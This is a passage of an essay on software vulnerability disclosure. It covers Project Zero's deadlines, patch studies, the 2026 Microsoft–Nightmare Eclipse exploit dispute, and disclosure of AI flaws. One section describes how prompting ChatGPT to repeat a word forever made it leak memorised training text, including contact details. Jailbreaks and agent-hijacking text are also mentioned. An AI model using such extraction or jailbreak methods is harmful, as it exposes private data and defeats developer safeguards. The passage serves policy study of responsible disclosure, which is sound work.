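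By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 reports and published 95 of them with no patch available, which gives the figure it usually quotes, 95.5% fixed under deadline. Project Zero also reports separate totals for the years since the grace period began, so subtracting these gives the totals for earlier years.

| | Before February 13, 2015 | From then to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 204 | 1,927 |
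| Fixed within 90 days | 169 (83%) | 1,629 (85%) |
| Fixed in the grace period | None available | 238 (12%) |
| Published without a patch | 35 (17%) | 60 (3%) |

The share of flaws that vendors fixed within the original 90 days hardly changed. Most of the apparent improvement came from counting fixes that arrived in the next 14 days, some of which would have been slightly late under the old rule. Some vendors probably now plan for day 104.

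Google (2015) reported a more favorable early result, with vendors fixing 95% of one group of flaws within 90 days, and concluded that deadlines appeared to be working. But the group included only the 73 flaws that Project Zero had both reported and seen fixed since October 1, 2014, about four and a half months earlier, so it couldn't yet include very slow fixes.

The 95.5% also leaves out flaws that vendors declined to fix. Schoen (2022) included them for 2019 to 2021. Of 376 reports, vendors had fixed 351 (93.4%) and refused to fix 14. Another 11 were still open, eight of them past their deadline. Both rates are high, but Microsoft, Apple and Google itself received nearly two-thirds of the reports, and large companies usually have the staff and update systems to respond.

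Project Zero says that one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and that another doubled the regularity of its security updates in response to the policy. No comparable group of reports went to the same vendors without a deadline, so other factors may have contributed. Project Zero writes detailed reports and often suggests a patch, and many vendors were investing more in security during these years anyway. It also acknowledges that some vendors fix its bugs before those reported without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from vendors taking longer to fix flaws reported by others.

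Google has extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines. The longest extension, 216 days, went to Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors that required changes by many companies. Four others involved Samsung's Exynos modem chips. Google withheld details of those flaws because skilled attackers could quickly have built an exploit that took over a phone remotely. Even a finder with a strong reputation to protect made exceptions when a fix was unusually hard or publication unusually dangerous, and vendors with such flaws could reasonably expect them.

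For more typical flaws, Project Zero argues that H is small. Each report usually covers only one of the several flaws an attacker must combine, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another way in. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline. The argument is plausible, but Project Zero is defending its own decisions to publish.

### Announcements before the deadline

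Some finders have tried to apply some of this pressure without publishing technical details. One was NGSSoftware, the company of David Litchfield, whose code may have served as a template for the Slammer worm. In 2002 it planned to wait one week after reporting a flaw, then announce that the flaw existed. The alert would name the product and advise users on reducing the risk.

Customers could then ask the vendor about the flaw by name, and the vendor couldn't claim that nobody had reported it. Advising users was awkward because an alert with instructions to switch off a feature or block a network port also shows attackers where to look.

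The Zero Day Initiative has bought flaws from independent finders since 2005 and passed them to vendors. At first it published only a list of reports awaiting a patch, with the vendor's name, the date of the report and a severity rating, so anyone could see which vendors were slow. Without a deadline, this publicity apparently didn't push many vendors to act, because by 2010 some serious flaws had been on the list for more than a year. That August the Zero Day Initiative added a six-month deadline, after which it would publish a limited advisory.

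On July 29, 2025, Project Zero began combining its 90-day disclosure deadline with a public announcement. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025) reports that within a week of telling a vendor about a flaw, Project Zero publicly names the vendor and the affected product, and gives the date it filed the report and the date the 90 days run out. Schneier had mixed feelings about the change.

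Project Zero says it aims to help companies that build products from other people's code. An early notice tells such a company to expect a fix, written by someone else, that it may need to ship. The notice probably also makes the threat of disclosure more credible, because journalists and customers know the date and would see if Project Zero let the deadline pass without publishing.

Finders have long disagreed about how much attackers learn from a notice that a flaw exists, without full details. Rain forest puppy thought such notices were futile, since other researchers would then be likely to find the flaw and might not follow his policy. He concluded that a finder who publishes anything should publish everything. Project Zero argues that an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that someone has found a flaw in a part of Android, because all complex software has flaws.

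Both can be right, depending on the size of the target. A notice that says only "a flaw in Windows" leaves an attacker tens of millions of lines of code to search. A similar notice about a small program that only opens image files could save an attacker much of that work, and the program's few volunteer maintainers may be less able to respond to the pressure.

### Whether publication brings patches sooner

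Schmehl asked in 2003 for better evidence than finders' stories. The main attempt to supply it is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus to measure how long vendors took to patch flaws before and after public disclosure. It estimated a hazard rate, the chance that a flaw still unpatched today gets a patch in the next short interval.

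Disclosure multiplied this rate by nearly two and a half. A vendor with a steady 1% chance of releasing a patch each day would take 100 days on average, while one with a 2.5% chance would take 40. The study also found that vendors responded faster to more severe flaws, and that open-source projects were quicker than closed-source vendors.

The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response* (2016), however, plotted the raw data the researchers had released for 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed flaws stayed open longer than those known only to the vendor. Its explanation was that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first.

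A second likely reason is that a flaw patched within ten days is usually fixed before anyone publishes it, while a flaw that the vendor neglects has months in which to become public. Comparing published flaws with unpublished ones would therefore make publication look harmful even if it had no effect. A hazard model can deal with this by counting a flaw as private until the day of publication and as public afterwards.

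Severity is harder to adjust for. Researchers can control for a published severity score, but a vendor knows things the score leaves out, such as how many large customers use the affected feature. The adjustment may also fail to account for why a flaw became public. If someone publishes a flaw because attackers are already using it, the vendor may hurry because of the attacks, and researchers will wrongly attribute the faster patch to publication.

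The estimate depends heavily on the statistical model, though its direction is consistent with the Bugtraq cases. Like Schmehl's test, it doesn't capture the effect of threats that worked. A vendor that patches on day 40 because CERT will publish on day 45 is recorded as patching quickly under secrecy, which reduces the measured effect of disclosure.

In the study, vendors patched flaws faster when CERT, which had a disclosure deadline, handled them. This hints that the threat of disclosure speeds patching. But CERT also had closer contact with vendors than most finders did, and may have handled more important flaws.

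*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) comes closer to separating the effect of the threat of disclosure from that of disclosure itself. It examines flaws shared by several vendors, for example because they had all used the same code. When one vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it and learn how to attack the others. Each vendor therefore faces a kind of disclosure deadline, set by whichever of the others patches first.

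The researchers measured time to patch and distinguished vendors that competed in the same market from those that shared a flaw but sold different products. A vendor might hurry to avoid losing customers to a direct rival. A company in another market poses no such threat, but it could still expose the flaw. Both kinds of vendor affected time to patch, as one would expect if the risk of exposure matters by itself. This isn't conclusive either, because vendors that share code may also help one another write the patch.

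### What publication gives attackers

Deadlines do harm if attackers use what finders publish. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) tried to measure this harm in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*. They used 14 honeypots, which are computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic reaching them is suspect. They chose 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one in nine periods of about a week, from November 2002 to December 2003. They classed a flaw as secret before it was published, published once it was public but had no patch, and patched once it had one.

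Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws and ignored the rest, whatever their finders did. This leaves little data for estimating how publication changed the number of attacks, and the two main methods give quite different answers.

The first method compares how attacks on published and secret flaws changed from one period to the next. It suggests that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day (standard error 0.33). Almost all of this comes from the first three comparisons. In one of them, the estimate is large because attacks on secret flaws fell steeply, while attacks on published flaws rose only slightly.

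Another of the three papers seems to contain an arithmetic error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, but the paper records this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign lowers the average effect of publication from 0.74 to about 0.25. It also lowers the paper's estimate of the attacks prevented by patching a known flaw from 0.48 a day to nearly zero.

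The second method, a regression that compares each flaw with itself over time, estimates the effect of publication at 0.11 attacks per day. Arora and colleagues considered this approach generally more robust. They give no standard error for this difference, but the standard errors of the two figures it compares are large enough that the true effect could easily be zero. Their simulations are also inconclusive. In one example publication raises attacks from about 5 a day to 5.2, while in another a published flaw still attracts about 35 a day a year later.

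Publication probably increased attacks somewhat, but this sample doesn't support a confident estimate of how much. The study also counted attempts, not damage, and honeypots attract mostly crude, automated attacks. The data wouldn't include a spy who quietly uses a secret flaw against one company, the kind of attacker supporters of disclosure worry about most.

Patches also helped attackers. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a vulnerability was published without a patch, but only 16 days after one was published with a patch. Arora and colleagues suggest that attackers use the patch to learn how to build an exploit, as Levy had argued in 1999, and count on many users being slow to install the patch. If so, a vendor that misses a deadline by a week or two may still release its patch before most attackers are ready, but its users will then have to install it quickly.

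## Microsoft and the researcher Nightmare Eclipse, 2026

In April 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse began publishing unpatched flaws in Microsoft's products, with working exploits. He later threatened further releases, some with dates, and was still publishing new exploits in November. The dispute is the most prominent recent use of full disclosure against a vendor. A vendor that gets a report from Project Zero knows it can keep an unpatched flaw from becoming public by releasing a fix in time, but it was much less clear what Microsoft could do to prevent the releases Nightmare Eclipse threatened.

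### The releases

The first flaw, BlueHammer, affected Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program. He published it on April 2 or 3 (accounts differ) and put the exploit on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. RedSun and UnDefend followed on April 16, YellowKey and GreenPlasma on May 13, and MiniPlasma on May 17, according to Guardsix's *YellowKey, GreenPlasma and MiniPlasma*.

Most of the six let someone who already has ordinary access to a computer take full control of it. The exceptions are UnDefend, which interferes with Defender, and YellowKey, which gets around disk encryption.

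Microsoft issues most of its fixes on one day each month, known as Patch Tuesday. *Nightmare-Eclipse* (2026), by the security company Barracuda, said he published immediately afterwards to keep the flaws unpatched for as long as possible. BlueHammer doesn't fit this pattern, but the other five came between one and five days after an update, and several later releases came within hours of one.

Attackers used at least three of the flaws. CISA (2026) added RedSun and UnDefend to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on May 20, and had already given US government agencies two weeks to patch BlueHammer or stop using the affected software. The evidence conflicts on whether attackers also used YellowKey. Sophos (2026) called it exploited in *June 2026 Patch Tuesday*, but in mid-September Burnel (2026), in *Windows Zero-Days*, still counted only three of the researcher's flaws in CISA's catalog.

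| Flaw | Published | Patched | Used in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer | April 2 or 3 | April 14 | Yes |
| RedSun | April 16 | By late May | Yes |
| UnDefend | April 16 | By late May | Yes |
| YellowKey | May 13 | June 9 | Yes according to Sophos, but not in CISA's catalog by mid-September |
| GreenPlasma | May 13 | June 9 | Not in CISA's catalog by mid-September |
| MiniPlasma | May 17 | June 9 | Not in CISA's catalog by mid-September |
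| RoguePlanet | June 9 or 10 | June 30 | Not in CISA's catalog by mid-September |
| ShieldBreak | By August 13 | By September 8 | Not in CISA's catalog by mid-September |
| SignDrop | November 10 | No patch by mid-November | Microsoft had no evidence of attacks by mid-November |

The threats began alongside the May releases. "My patience is running out; you're making everyone else pay for it," he wrote in a post quoted in Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Dispute with Security Researcher Escalates as Sides Trade Threats* (2026). He promised a release on July 14, that month's Patch Tuesday, and told Microsoft he would "make sure your bones are shattered that day". Around the start of June, he said he would disclose another flaw later that month.

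Nightmare Eclipse released RoguePlanet hours after the June update that fixed the three May flaws, according to *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day* (Constantin, 2026). He published GreatXML the same week, then LegacyHive and, in mid-August, ShieldBreak. In early September he turned to other vendors, releasing three exploits for CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast products, as described in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* (Arghire, 2026). He targeted Defender again with ShieldCrash on September 8 and with another exploit later that month.

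The latest release, SignDrop, seems less serious than he suggested. He estimated it might affect 80% of Windows installations. Will Dormann, a researcher who got the exploit to work, found that only one of his many machines was vulnerable, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Windows 0-Day Dropped By Disgruntled Researcher Hands Hackers System Rights* (2026). Microsoft said Defender blocked attempts to use it.

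### Two accounts of what came first

Microsoft first responded publicly on May 27. Its security response centre wrote in *A shared responsibility* that nobody had shared the details of the six flaws with it before their release. According to Simpson's *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), the researcher says he reported the flaws, with exploit code, before publishing them.

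Other reports suggest a way to reconcile the two. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* reported that, after an apparent disagreement over a disclosure, he released several flaws that he hadn't reported. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, described the releases as retaliation for Microsoft's handling of earlier private reports. He complained that Microsoft responded slowly and at least once demanded a video of an exploit before it would assess his report. If Microsoft mishandled reports about other flaws, its statement about these six could still be true. This seems to me the most likely explanation, but it contradicts Simpson's version.

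Nightmare Eclipse said that Microsoft had deleted the account he used to report bugs, withheld payments for his reports and removed his name from at least one security advisory. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company doesn't remove researchers' accounts from its reporting portal and couldn't confirm which account he meant. Microsoft also wrote that it accepts reports from anyone, whatever their past dealings with the company.

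In September he gave a different explanation and identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, who had worked in Germany for the same security response centre. As Burnel retells his account, Microsoft told him in September 2024 that he had put customers at risk by sharing information about a vulnerability with outsiders. He said Microsoft never specified the vulnerability or the outsiders. He turned down a settlement that had reached €55,000 plus a year's salary and sued for unfair dismissal in Cologne. He lost on almost every point, at a cost of more than $200,000.

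Naceri called the releases a protest against this dismissal and said "it was never about the bounties". That seems to conflict with his complaints in May about unpaid bounties, though he could have had both grievances. Microsoft had not publicly responded to his account by mid-September, so most of what is known about the dismissal comes from him.

### Microsoft's counter-threat

In the finder's calculation, H includes retaliation, and a vendor can try to raise H. In its May post, Microsoft called uncoordinated releases of exploit code "never justifiable". It said its Digital Crimes Unit, which takes legal action against cybercriminals, would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Microsoft didn't name the researcher or say it would sue him, but many security researchers read the post as a threat to sue.

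Nightmare Eclipse had already lost his GitHub account. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security analyst quoted in Windows Central's *They will ruin my life*, said that GitLab, another code-sharing site, had removed the researcher too. This did little to stop him from publishing. He posted SignDrop on GitHub in November, and Bugtraq, an older outlet for people who find vulnerabilities, had relaunched in August.

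The legal threat was also weaker than it sounded. According to *Policy Pulse*, prosecutors had never charged a researcher under the main US computer crime law solely for publishing exploit code. Fighting a case can ruin even a defendant who wins, so the threat could still frighten researchers who had savings and a career to protect. Naceri, by his own account, had already lost his job and a large sum of money, so Microsoft had less to threaten him with.

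Other researchers reacted angrily. Katie Moussouris, who designed Microsoft's original bug bounty program, objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which she said vendors use only when they want to call somebody irresponsible. The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more* quotes her as saying that "non-disclosure is far worse" than publishing an unpatched flaw, and that vendors' threats drive researchers towards non-disclosure.

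Beaumont pointed out that Microsoft had once hired SandboxEscaper, a researcher who had published exploits for its products without warning. Within a day of the post, dozens of Windows security researchers had described their own bad experiences of reporting flaws to Microsoft. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems thought that either side, or both, might have been unreasonable, but that Microsoft, as the world's largest software vendor, had to be "the adult in the room".

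On June 1 Microsoft backed down, at least partly. It wrote on X that it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research", and admitted that some of its dealings with researchers had fallen short. It kept an exception for people who break the law and cause real harm through malicious activity. Attackers had already used three of Naceri's exploits, so it isn't clear whether Microsoft would apply that exception to him.

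Microsoft's post was meant to discourage him, but it may have increased the number of flaws he could publish. The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash* reported his claim that other researchers had approached him since, and that some had given him vulnerabilities.

Some survey evidence suggests that legal threats affect finders more generally. Simpson cites a survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, in which 60% of researchers said fear of legal action might put them off working with a vendor. About 92% still took part in some form of coordinated disclosure, and 70% expected regular updates while the vendor worked on the flaw. Those who went public instead often did so after communication with the vendor broke down.

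The 60% figure measures what researchers thought they might do, but doesn't show what they would do instead. The vendor faces more pressure if a finder bypasses it and publishes, and none if the finder says nothing. Moussouris expects more silence. Naceri's case, and the researchers who reportedly came to him, suggest that some will publish or let someone else do it.

Simpson also describes a harsher response by a much smaller company. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found flaws in Voatz, a mobile voting app used in several US elections. The company denied the findings and withdrew its legal protections for independent researchers. Some of the people involved said it had also reported a researcher to the FBI. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for many companies, then removed Voatz from its platform.

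Voatz therefore lost some of its access to outside testers by retaliating. Microsoft runs its own reporting portal, which no platform can take away, and this may be one reason it felt able to use such language. But Microsoft still depends on researchers choosing to use the portal.

### Faster patches and their cost

Microsoft fixed BlueHammer within two weeks of its release. The other five flaws from April and May took three to about six weeks, and RoguePlanet took three weeks. These times are short compared with Project Zero's 90-day deadline, and the RoguePlanet fix came outside the monthly schedule, so Microsoft was probably hurrying. This fits the finding by Arora and colleagues that publication speeds up patching.

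It is weaker evidence that the threats worked. If Microsoft hadn't heard of the flaws beforehand, a threat to publish them couldn't have sped up the patches, because its engineers didn't know what to fix. A promise of something terrible on July 14 might persuade a company to keep more staff on call that day, but it doesn't identify the faulty code.

Some of the patches may also have been poor. Naceri said that ShieldBreak showed Microsoft hadn't properly fixed RoguePlanet, according to *Après que Microsoft a menacé d'intenter une action en justice*, and Burnel described ShieldCrash as a way around the patch for ShieldBreak. Haste may explain this, but Microsoft's first patch for the flaw behind MiniPlasma was also inadequate. Microsoft issued it in December 2020, after a private report from James Forshaw of Project Zero, and needed a second fix in June 2026. Probably the best argument in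 Naceri's favor is that coordinated disclosure had left users with an inadequate patch for more than five years, and his release got Microsoft to correct it.

The releases that produced these gains also exposed users to attacks. According to Barracuda, the security firm Huntress had confirmed attacks by April 10, about a week after the BlueHammer release and four days before the patch. Because the attacks came so soon, the attackers probably used his code instead of finding the flaw themselves. Anyone could download working exploits for RedSun and UnDefend for about a month before Microsoft finished its fixes. These exploits did less damage than a worm like Slammer could because most of them only help someone who already has some access to a computer, but intruders often have that access.

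He could have avoided much of this harm, and still put pressure on Microsoft, by reporting the flaws privately with a 90-day deadline. Microsoft would have had time to prepare the patches, and he could have published if it missed the deadline. Publishing just after Patch Tuesday tended to lengthen the period in which users had no protection, which makes sense as a way to punish Microsoft but is a bad way to get flaws fixed.

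Changes in Microsoft's policy are harder to credit to Naceri. In its June 1 statement, Microsoft responded to the backlash against its own post and mostly withdrew a threat it had made five days earlier. In October Microsoft (2026) introduced "Complete" and "Not Complete" assessments for bug bounty reports, but it is unclear whether the dispute influenced this change. There is also no sign that Naceri got what he wanted for himself.

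### A threat with no clear way out

Few finders have been as believable as Naceri. By June, Microsoft had strong reason to think he would publish again, he was clearly able to, and each release embarrassed the company. Microsoft could repair each flaw, but that did not stop him from releasing the next. The third condition therefore failed for the dispute as a whole, because Microsoft could not end the embarrassment by fixing its software.

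The vendor's calculation needs a small change to show why this matters. It assumed that a vendor which does what the finder wants avoids the loss. Let p₀ be the chance of publication if the vendor refuses and p₁ the chance if it complies. If C now stands for the cost of meeting the finder's demand, whatever that is, the vendor complies when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Under Project Zero's policy, a vendor that fixes a flaw in time cuts the chance that the flaw is published unpatched from nearly one to nearly zero. In Naceri's case, the chance of more releases without a settlement (p₀) was high, but the chance with one (p₁) was unknown. Suppose, with invented figures, that more releases would cost Microsoft $20 million and a settlement would cost $1 million. If settling cut the chance of more releases from 0.95 to 0.2, it would save an expected $15 million, and Microsoft should settle. If settling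 cut the chance only to 0.93, it would save an expected $400,000, and Microsoft should refuse, even though Naceri would almost certainly publish more.

His public posts gave Microsoft little help in estimating p₁. In May he complained that Microsoft wouldn't resolve the situation "like adults". He could have wanted money, an apology, his account or all three. In September he said he had only asked to be allowed to stay in Germany. By then he had also published exploits against CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast, which played no part in the dismissal as he described it, so Microsoft might well have doubted that a settlement would end the releases.

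A settlement would also have shown other dismissed employees and unhappy finders that publishing exploits gets results, and Microsoft could have expected more of them to try it. Rain forest puppy had warned finders in 2000 against anything that looked like extortion. A demand for personal redress comes much closer to extortion than a demand for a patch, which at least leaves the vendor with better software if it fixes the flaw.

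The Exploitarium release of June 2026 went further, publishing more than 30 exploits with no prior report to the vendors and no demand. The vendors had no decision to make until the exploits were out, so p₀ and p₁ were equal and the left side of the inequality was zero, however large L was. The release may have hurried the patches that followed, as publication often does, but it gave vendors no reason to fix anything beforehand. Attackers benefited as much as they would have if someone had published the exploits to enforce a deadline.

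## AI flaws that a developer can fix

Some flaws in AI products are close enough to software bugs that a finder can report them privately and set a disclosure deadline. In the clearest example, ten researchers reported a flaw in ChatGPT in 2023. Seven of them were affiliated with Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI.

### Training data from ChatGPT

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, and someone who gets a model to repeat it may recover private or copyrighted material. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first measured this in nine open models whose training data anyone can inspect. About 0.2% to 1.4% of these models' output was memorised. The model behind ChatGPT at first seemed to have memorised almost nothing.

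The researchers then found that telling ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it stop behaving like a chatbot and produce passages from its training data, about 150 times as often as usual. They checked its output against nine terabytes of text from the web. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 passages, some with real people's contact details. They estimated that a bigger budget would yield over ten times as much.

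The researchers first noticed the odd behaviour on July 11, told OpenAI on August 30, and published on November 28. That gave OpenAI 90 days, the same period Project Zero gives vendors. Waiting much longer might not have kept the trick secret, because several other people had found it independently in early August, although they didn't realise the strange text was training data.

After publication, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT now flagged requests to repeat a word forever as violations. OpenAI may have done more before the deadline, because Nasr and colleagues wrote that they believed it was now safe to publish, but their disclosure statement doesn't describe a fix. The case shows that people who find a flaw can set an AI developer a deadline without much trouble. It is weak evidence that the deadline made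 OpenAI move faster, since the company had its own reasons to stop a leak of personal data.

The reported change was also narrow. Blocking one kind of prompt stops one exploit, but the model still contains the memorised text, and a different prompt might extract it. A complete fix would probably require training a new model on cleaner data. A later version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), describes two attacks that recovered thousands of passages from ChatGPT and other commercial models.

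### Grok's images of real people

In January 2026, public exposure made another developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, restrict a feature of its chatbot, Grok, this time without any private report. People can use Grok inside Musk's social network, X. Many users were asking it to edit photographs of real women and girls to show them in bikinis or lingerie, and the results appeared publicly on X.

X first blamed the users. On January 4 it warned people against using Grok to make illegal content, and by January 7 it had announced no limits on Grok's image generation, according to Zeale (2026). Two days later xAI restricted the feature to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had by then counted thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. The restriction reduced the number of people who could abuse the feature, but subscribers still could.

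On January 14 the company announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing, and Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirmed that the block applied to subscribers too. But Futurism (2026) found that Grok's separate app and website were still producing photorealistic nude images of real people the next day, and TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that users could easily get around the restriction on X.

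The block came only ten days after a warning, and xAI had little apparent reason to act without the publicity. But journalists and researchers also had powerful help from governments. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that several countries threatened to suspend X and Grok unless the company removed the feature. Losing access to whole countries makes L much larger than bad press does, and C was modest because xAI could restrict one feature and keep selling the rest of the product. A researcher with the same evidence but no government support would probably have achieved less.

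Like the EZPhotoSales case, this is evidence about exposure rather than threats, because nobody offered xAI silence in exchange for a fix. Publishing the count of images was also unusually easy to justify, because abusers learned nothing from it that would help them. They could already see on X how other users were making the images.

On January 15, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over images of this kind. xAI countersued, alleging she had violated its terms of service, according to a BBC report cited in Futurism's timeline. St. Clair was not testing Grok, but people who test AI models have reason to worry about the same kind of claim.

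### Testing without permission

Anyone with an account can test a released model without signing the contract that evaluators usually sign to get access before release. But users must accept the developer's terms, which may forbid the test.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". A later passage allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", so it's unclear where permitted evaluation ends. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also forbid individual users from extracting output automatically, which rules out most large tests through an ordinary ChatGPT account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking (prompting a model in a way that gets past its safeguards) without Anthropic's authorisation.

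Both companies can close the accounts of people who break these rules. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 11.4 million accounts banned for all causes in the first half of 2026. At that scale, a researcher could easily lose an account without anyone at the company deciding to punish research.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. It describes one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who helped show that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without explanation. To replace a suspended account, he had to pay again and get around bans on credit cards and email addresses, and he soon spent hundreds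 of dollars.

They withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers. Their broader observations come from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do this work, so those observations can't measure how common suspensions are or how many people never started it.

Closing a finder's account makes the next finding harder to get, and it adds to H for anyone whose other research depends on the same account. The finder can still publish what they already know. Longpre and colleagues also described researchers who chose to study milder flaws or who told only close contacts about sensitive ones.

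Researchers can avoid the problem by downloading an open model such as Meta's Llama and testing it on their own computers, where no company can close their account. This gives them more freedom to publish, which is the first condition, but largely removes the third, an available fix, because the developer can't repair downloaded copies.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules, and not to be the only judge of good faith. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to make reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, to offer appeals, and to restore accounts closed by mistake.

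In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The time limit matters for leverage because researchers could still publish the details if the developer did nothing.

One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answered that the legal protection depends on what someone did, so an attacker who broke the rules would gain nothing by making that claim. Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is harder, because a developer has to decide quickly whether to cut off someone who is asking for dangerous material. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, but conceded that this could fail if developers chose only a few partners or left out their critics.

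A second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), dealt with how reports reach developers. It called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, protection for the people who submit reports, and a central hub to collect the reports, because the same flaw often affects several companies' models. Cohen and Sherrets, who helped write the paper, summarise it in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*.

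Nicholas Carlini, who helped find the ChatGPT flaw, had described the need for something like this hub at a workshop the year before. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), he compared the fixed procedures of software testing with his own practice for AI flaws, which was to write a paper and post it online. He didn't know whom to tell when a flaw in one company's model also affected every business that had built a product on it. A hub would help with that, but it wouldn't make a developer act on the reports. CERT had much the same difficulty with vendors before it adopted its 45-day deadline.

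### What developers have adopted

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft by Longpre and colleagues, although the limits of that protection remained unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026 HackerOne, the platform that had removed Voatz, published an *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service and agrees not to sue or report the researcher. The statement doesn't mention closing accounts, so it offers the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted but leaves out much of the technical protection. In its announcement, HackerOne (2026) named no AI developer that had adopted the statement.

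OpenAI and Anthropic have kept to their own, narrower programs. In March OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of some safety flaws, such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may consider other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which nearly makes the third condition an entry requirement. OpenAI (2025) also excludes jailbreaks from its policy on vulnerability records, under which it asks finders to keep details private while it works on a fix, with no time limit.

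OpenAI runs a private biology program that pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the company's entire biosafety test (OpenAI, 2026). Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They test the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge of pathogens.

Anthropic's general bounty program also excludes jailbreaks, though the company accepts reports of them by email and has a separate program for those that unlock hacking abilities. As of May 2026, the general program's rules restrict what finders can say more than OpenAI's do. Anthropic asks finders not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives written permission. It says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but it gives no date after which they may publish without that permission.

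Anthropic also withholds legal protection from anyone who threatens to disclose a flaw "in an irresponsible manner", and requires reports to be "unconditional". Anthropic itself decides whether a finder acted in good faith. A rule against extortion is reasonable, but a finder who sends Anthropic a report with a firm 90-day deadline can't be sure whether the deadline breaks the rule. The same deadline would be normal under the terms that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

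### Filters and the knowledge behind them

A developer can restrict users' access to a model's knowledge of virology by training the model to refuse some questions, running a classifier (a second AI system that screens requests and answers), and watching for suspicious accounts. These measures leave the knowledge in the model, and the developer may want it there. Anthropic, for example, lets some users apply for access with adjusted safeguards through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

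The vendor's sum needs another term for such partial fixes. It assumed that a timely fix reduces the loss to zero. Let r be the share of the loss that remains if the finder publishes after the fix. If the chance of publication, p, is the same either way, the developer acts when

p × (1 − r) × L > C

Suppose, with invented figures, that the finder will certainly publish, the loss L is $10 million and a fix costs $2 million. The developer will pay for a patch that leaves a tenth of the loss, because it saves $9 million, but not for a filter that leaves nine-tenths, because it saves only $1 million.

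In the ChatGPT case, r was probably high, because news that the model had memorised people's contact details was embarrassing whether or not the developer blocked one prompt. Blocking the prompt was still worthwhile because it had very little downside. With virology, r depends on whether customers and governments accept a filter as a solution, and a good filter has a bigger downside because it also turns away legitimate users.

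Jailbreaks fall somewhere between bugs and capabilities. A developer can often block a particular method once someone reports it, but Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks allows for some that will take a long time to fix. The scale gives a jailbreak the maximum score for discoverability if it is already public, and may give it zero if a trusted finder keeps it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but a finder who stays quiet can lose leverage because the problem looks less urgent.

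The table applies the four conditions to each kind of finding.

| Finding | Freedom to publish | Cost to the developer | Available fix | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memorised text | Yes, with some risk to the account | Privacy and copyright complaints | For the prompt, but not the memorised text | Strong, with a 90-day deadline that the finders kept |
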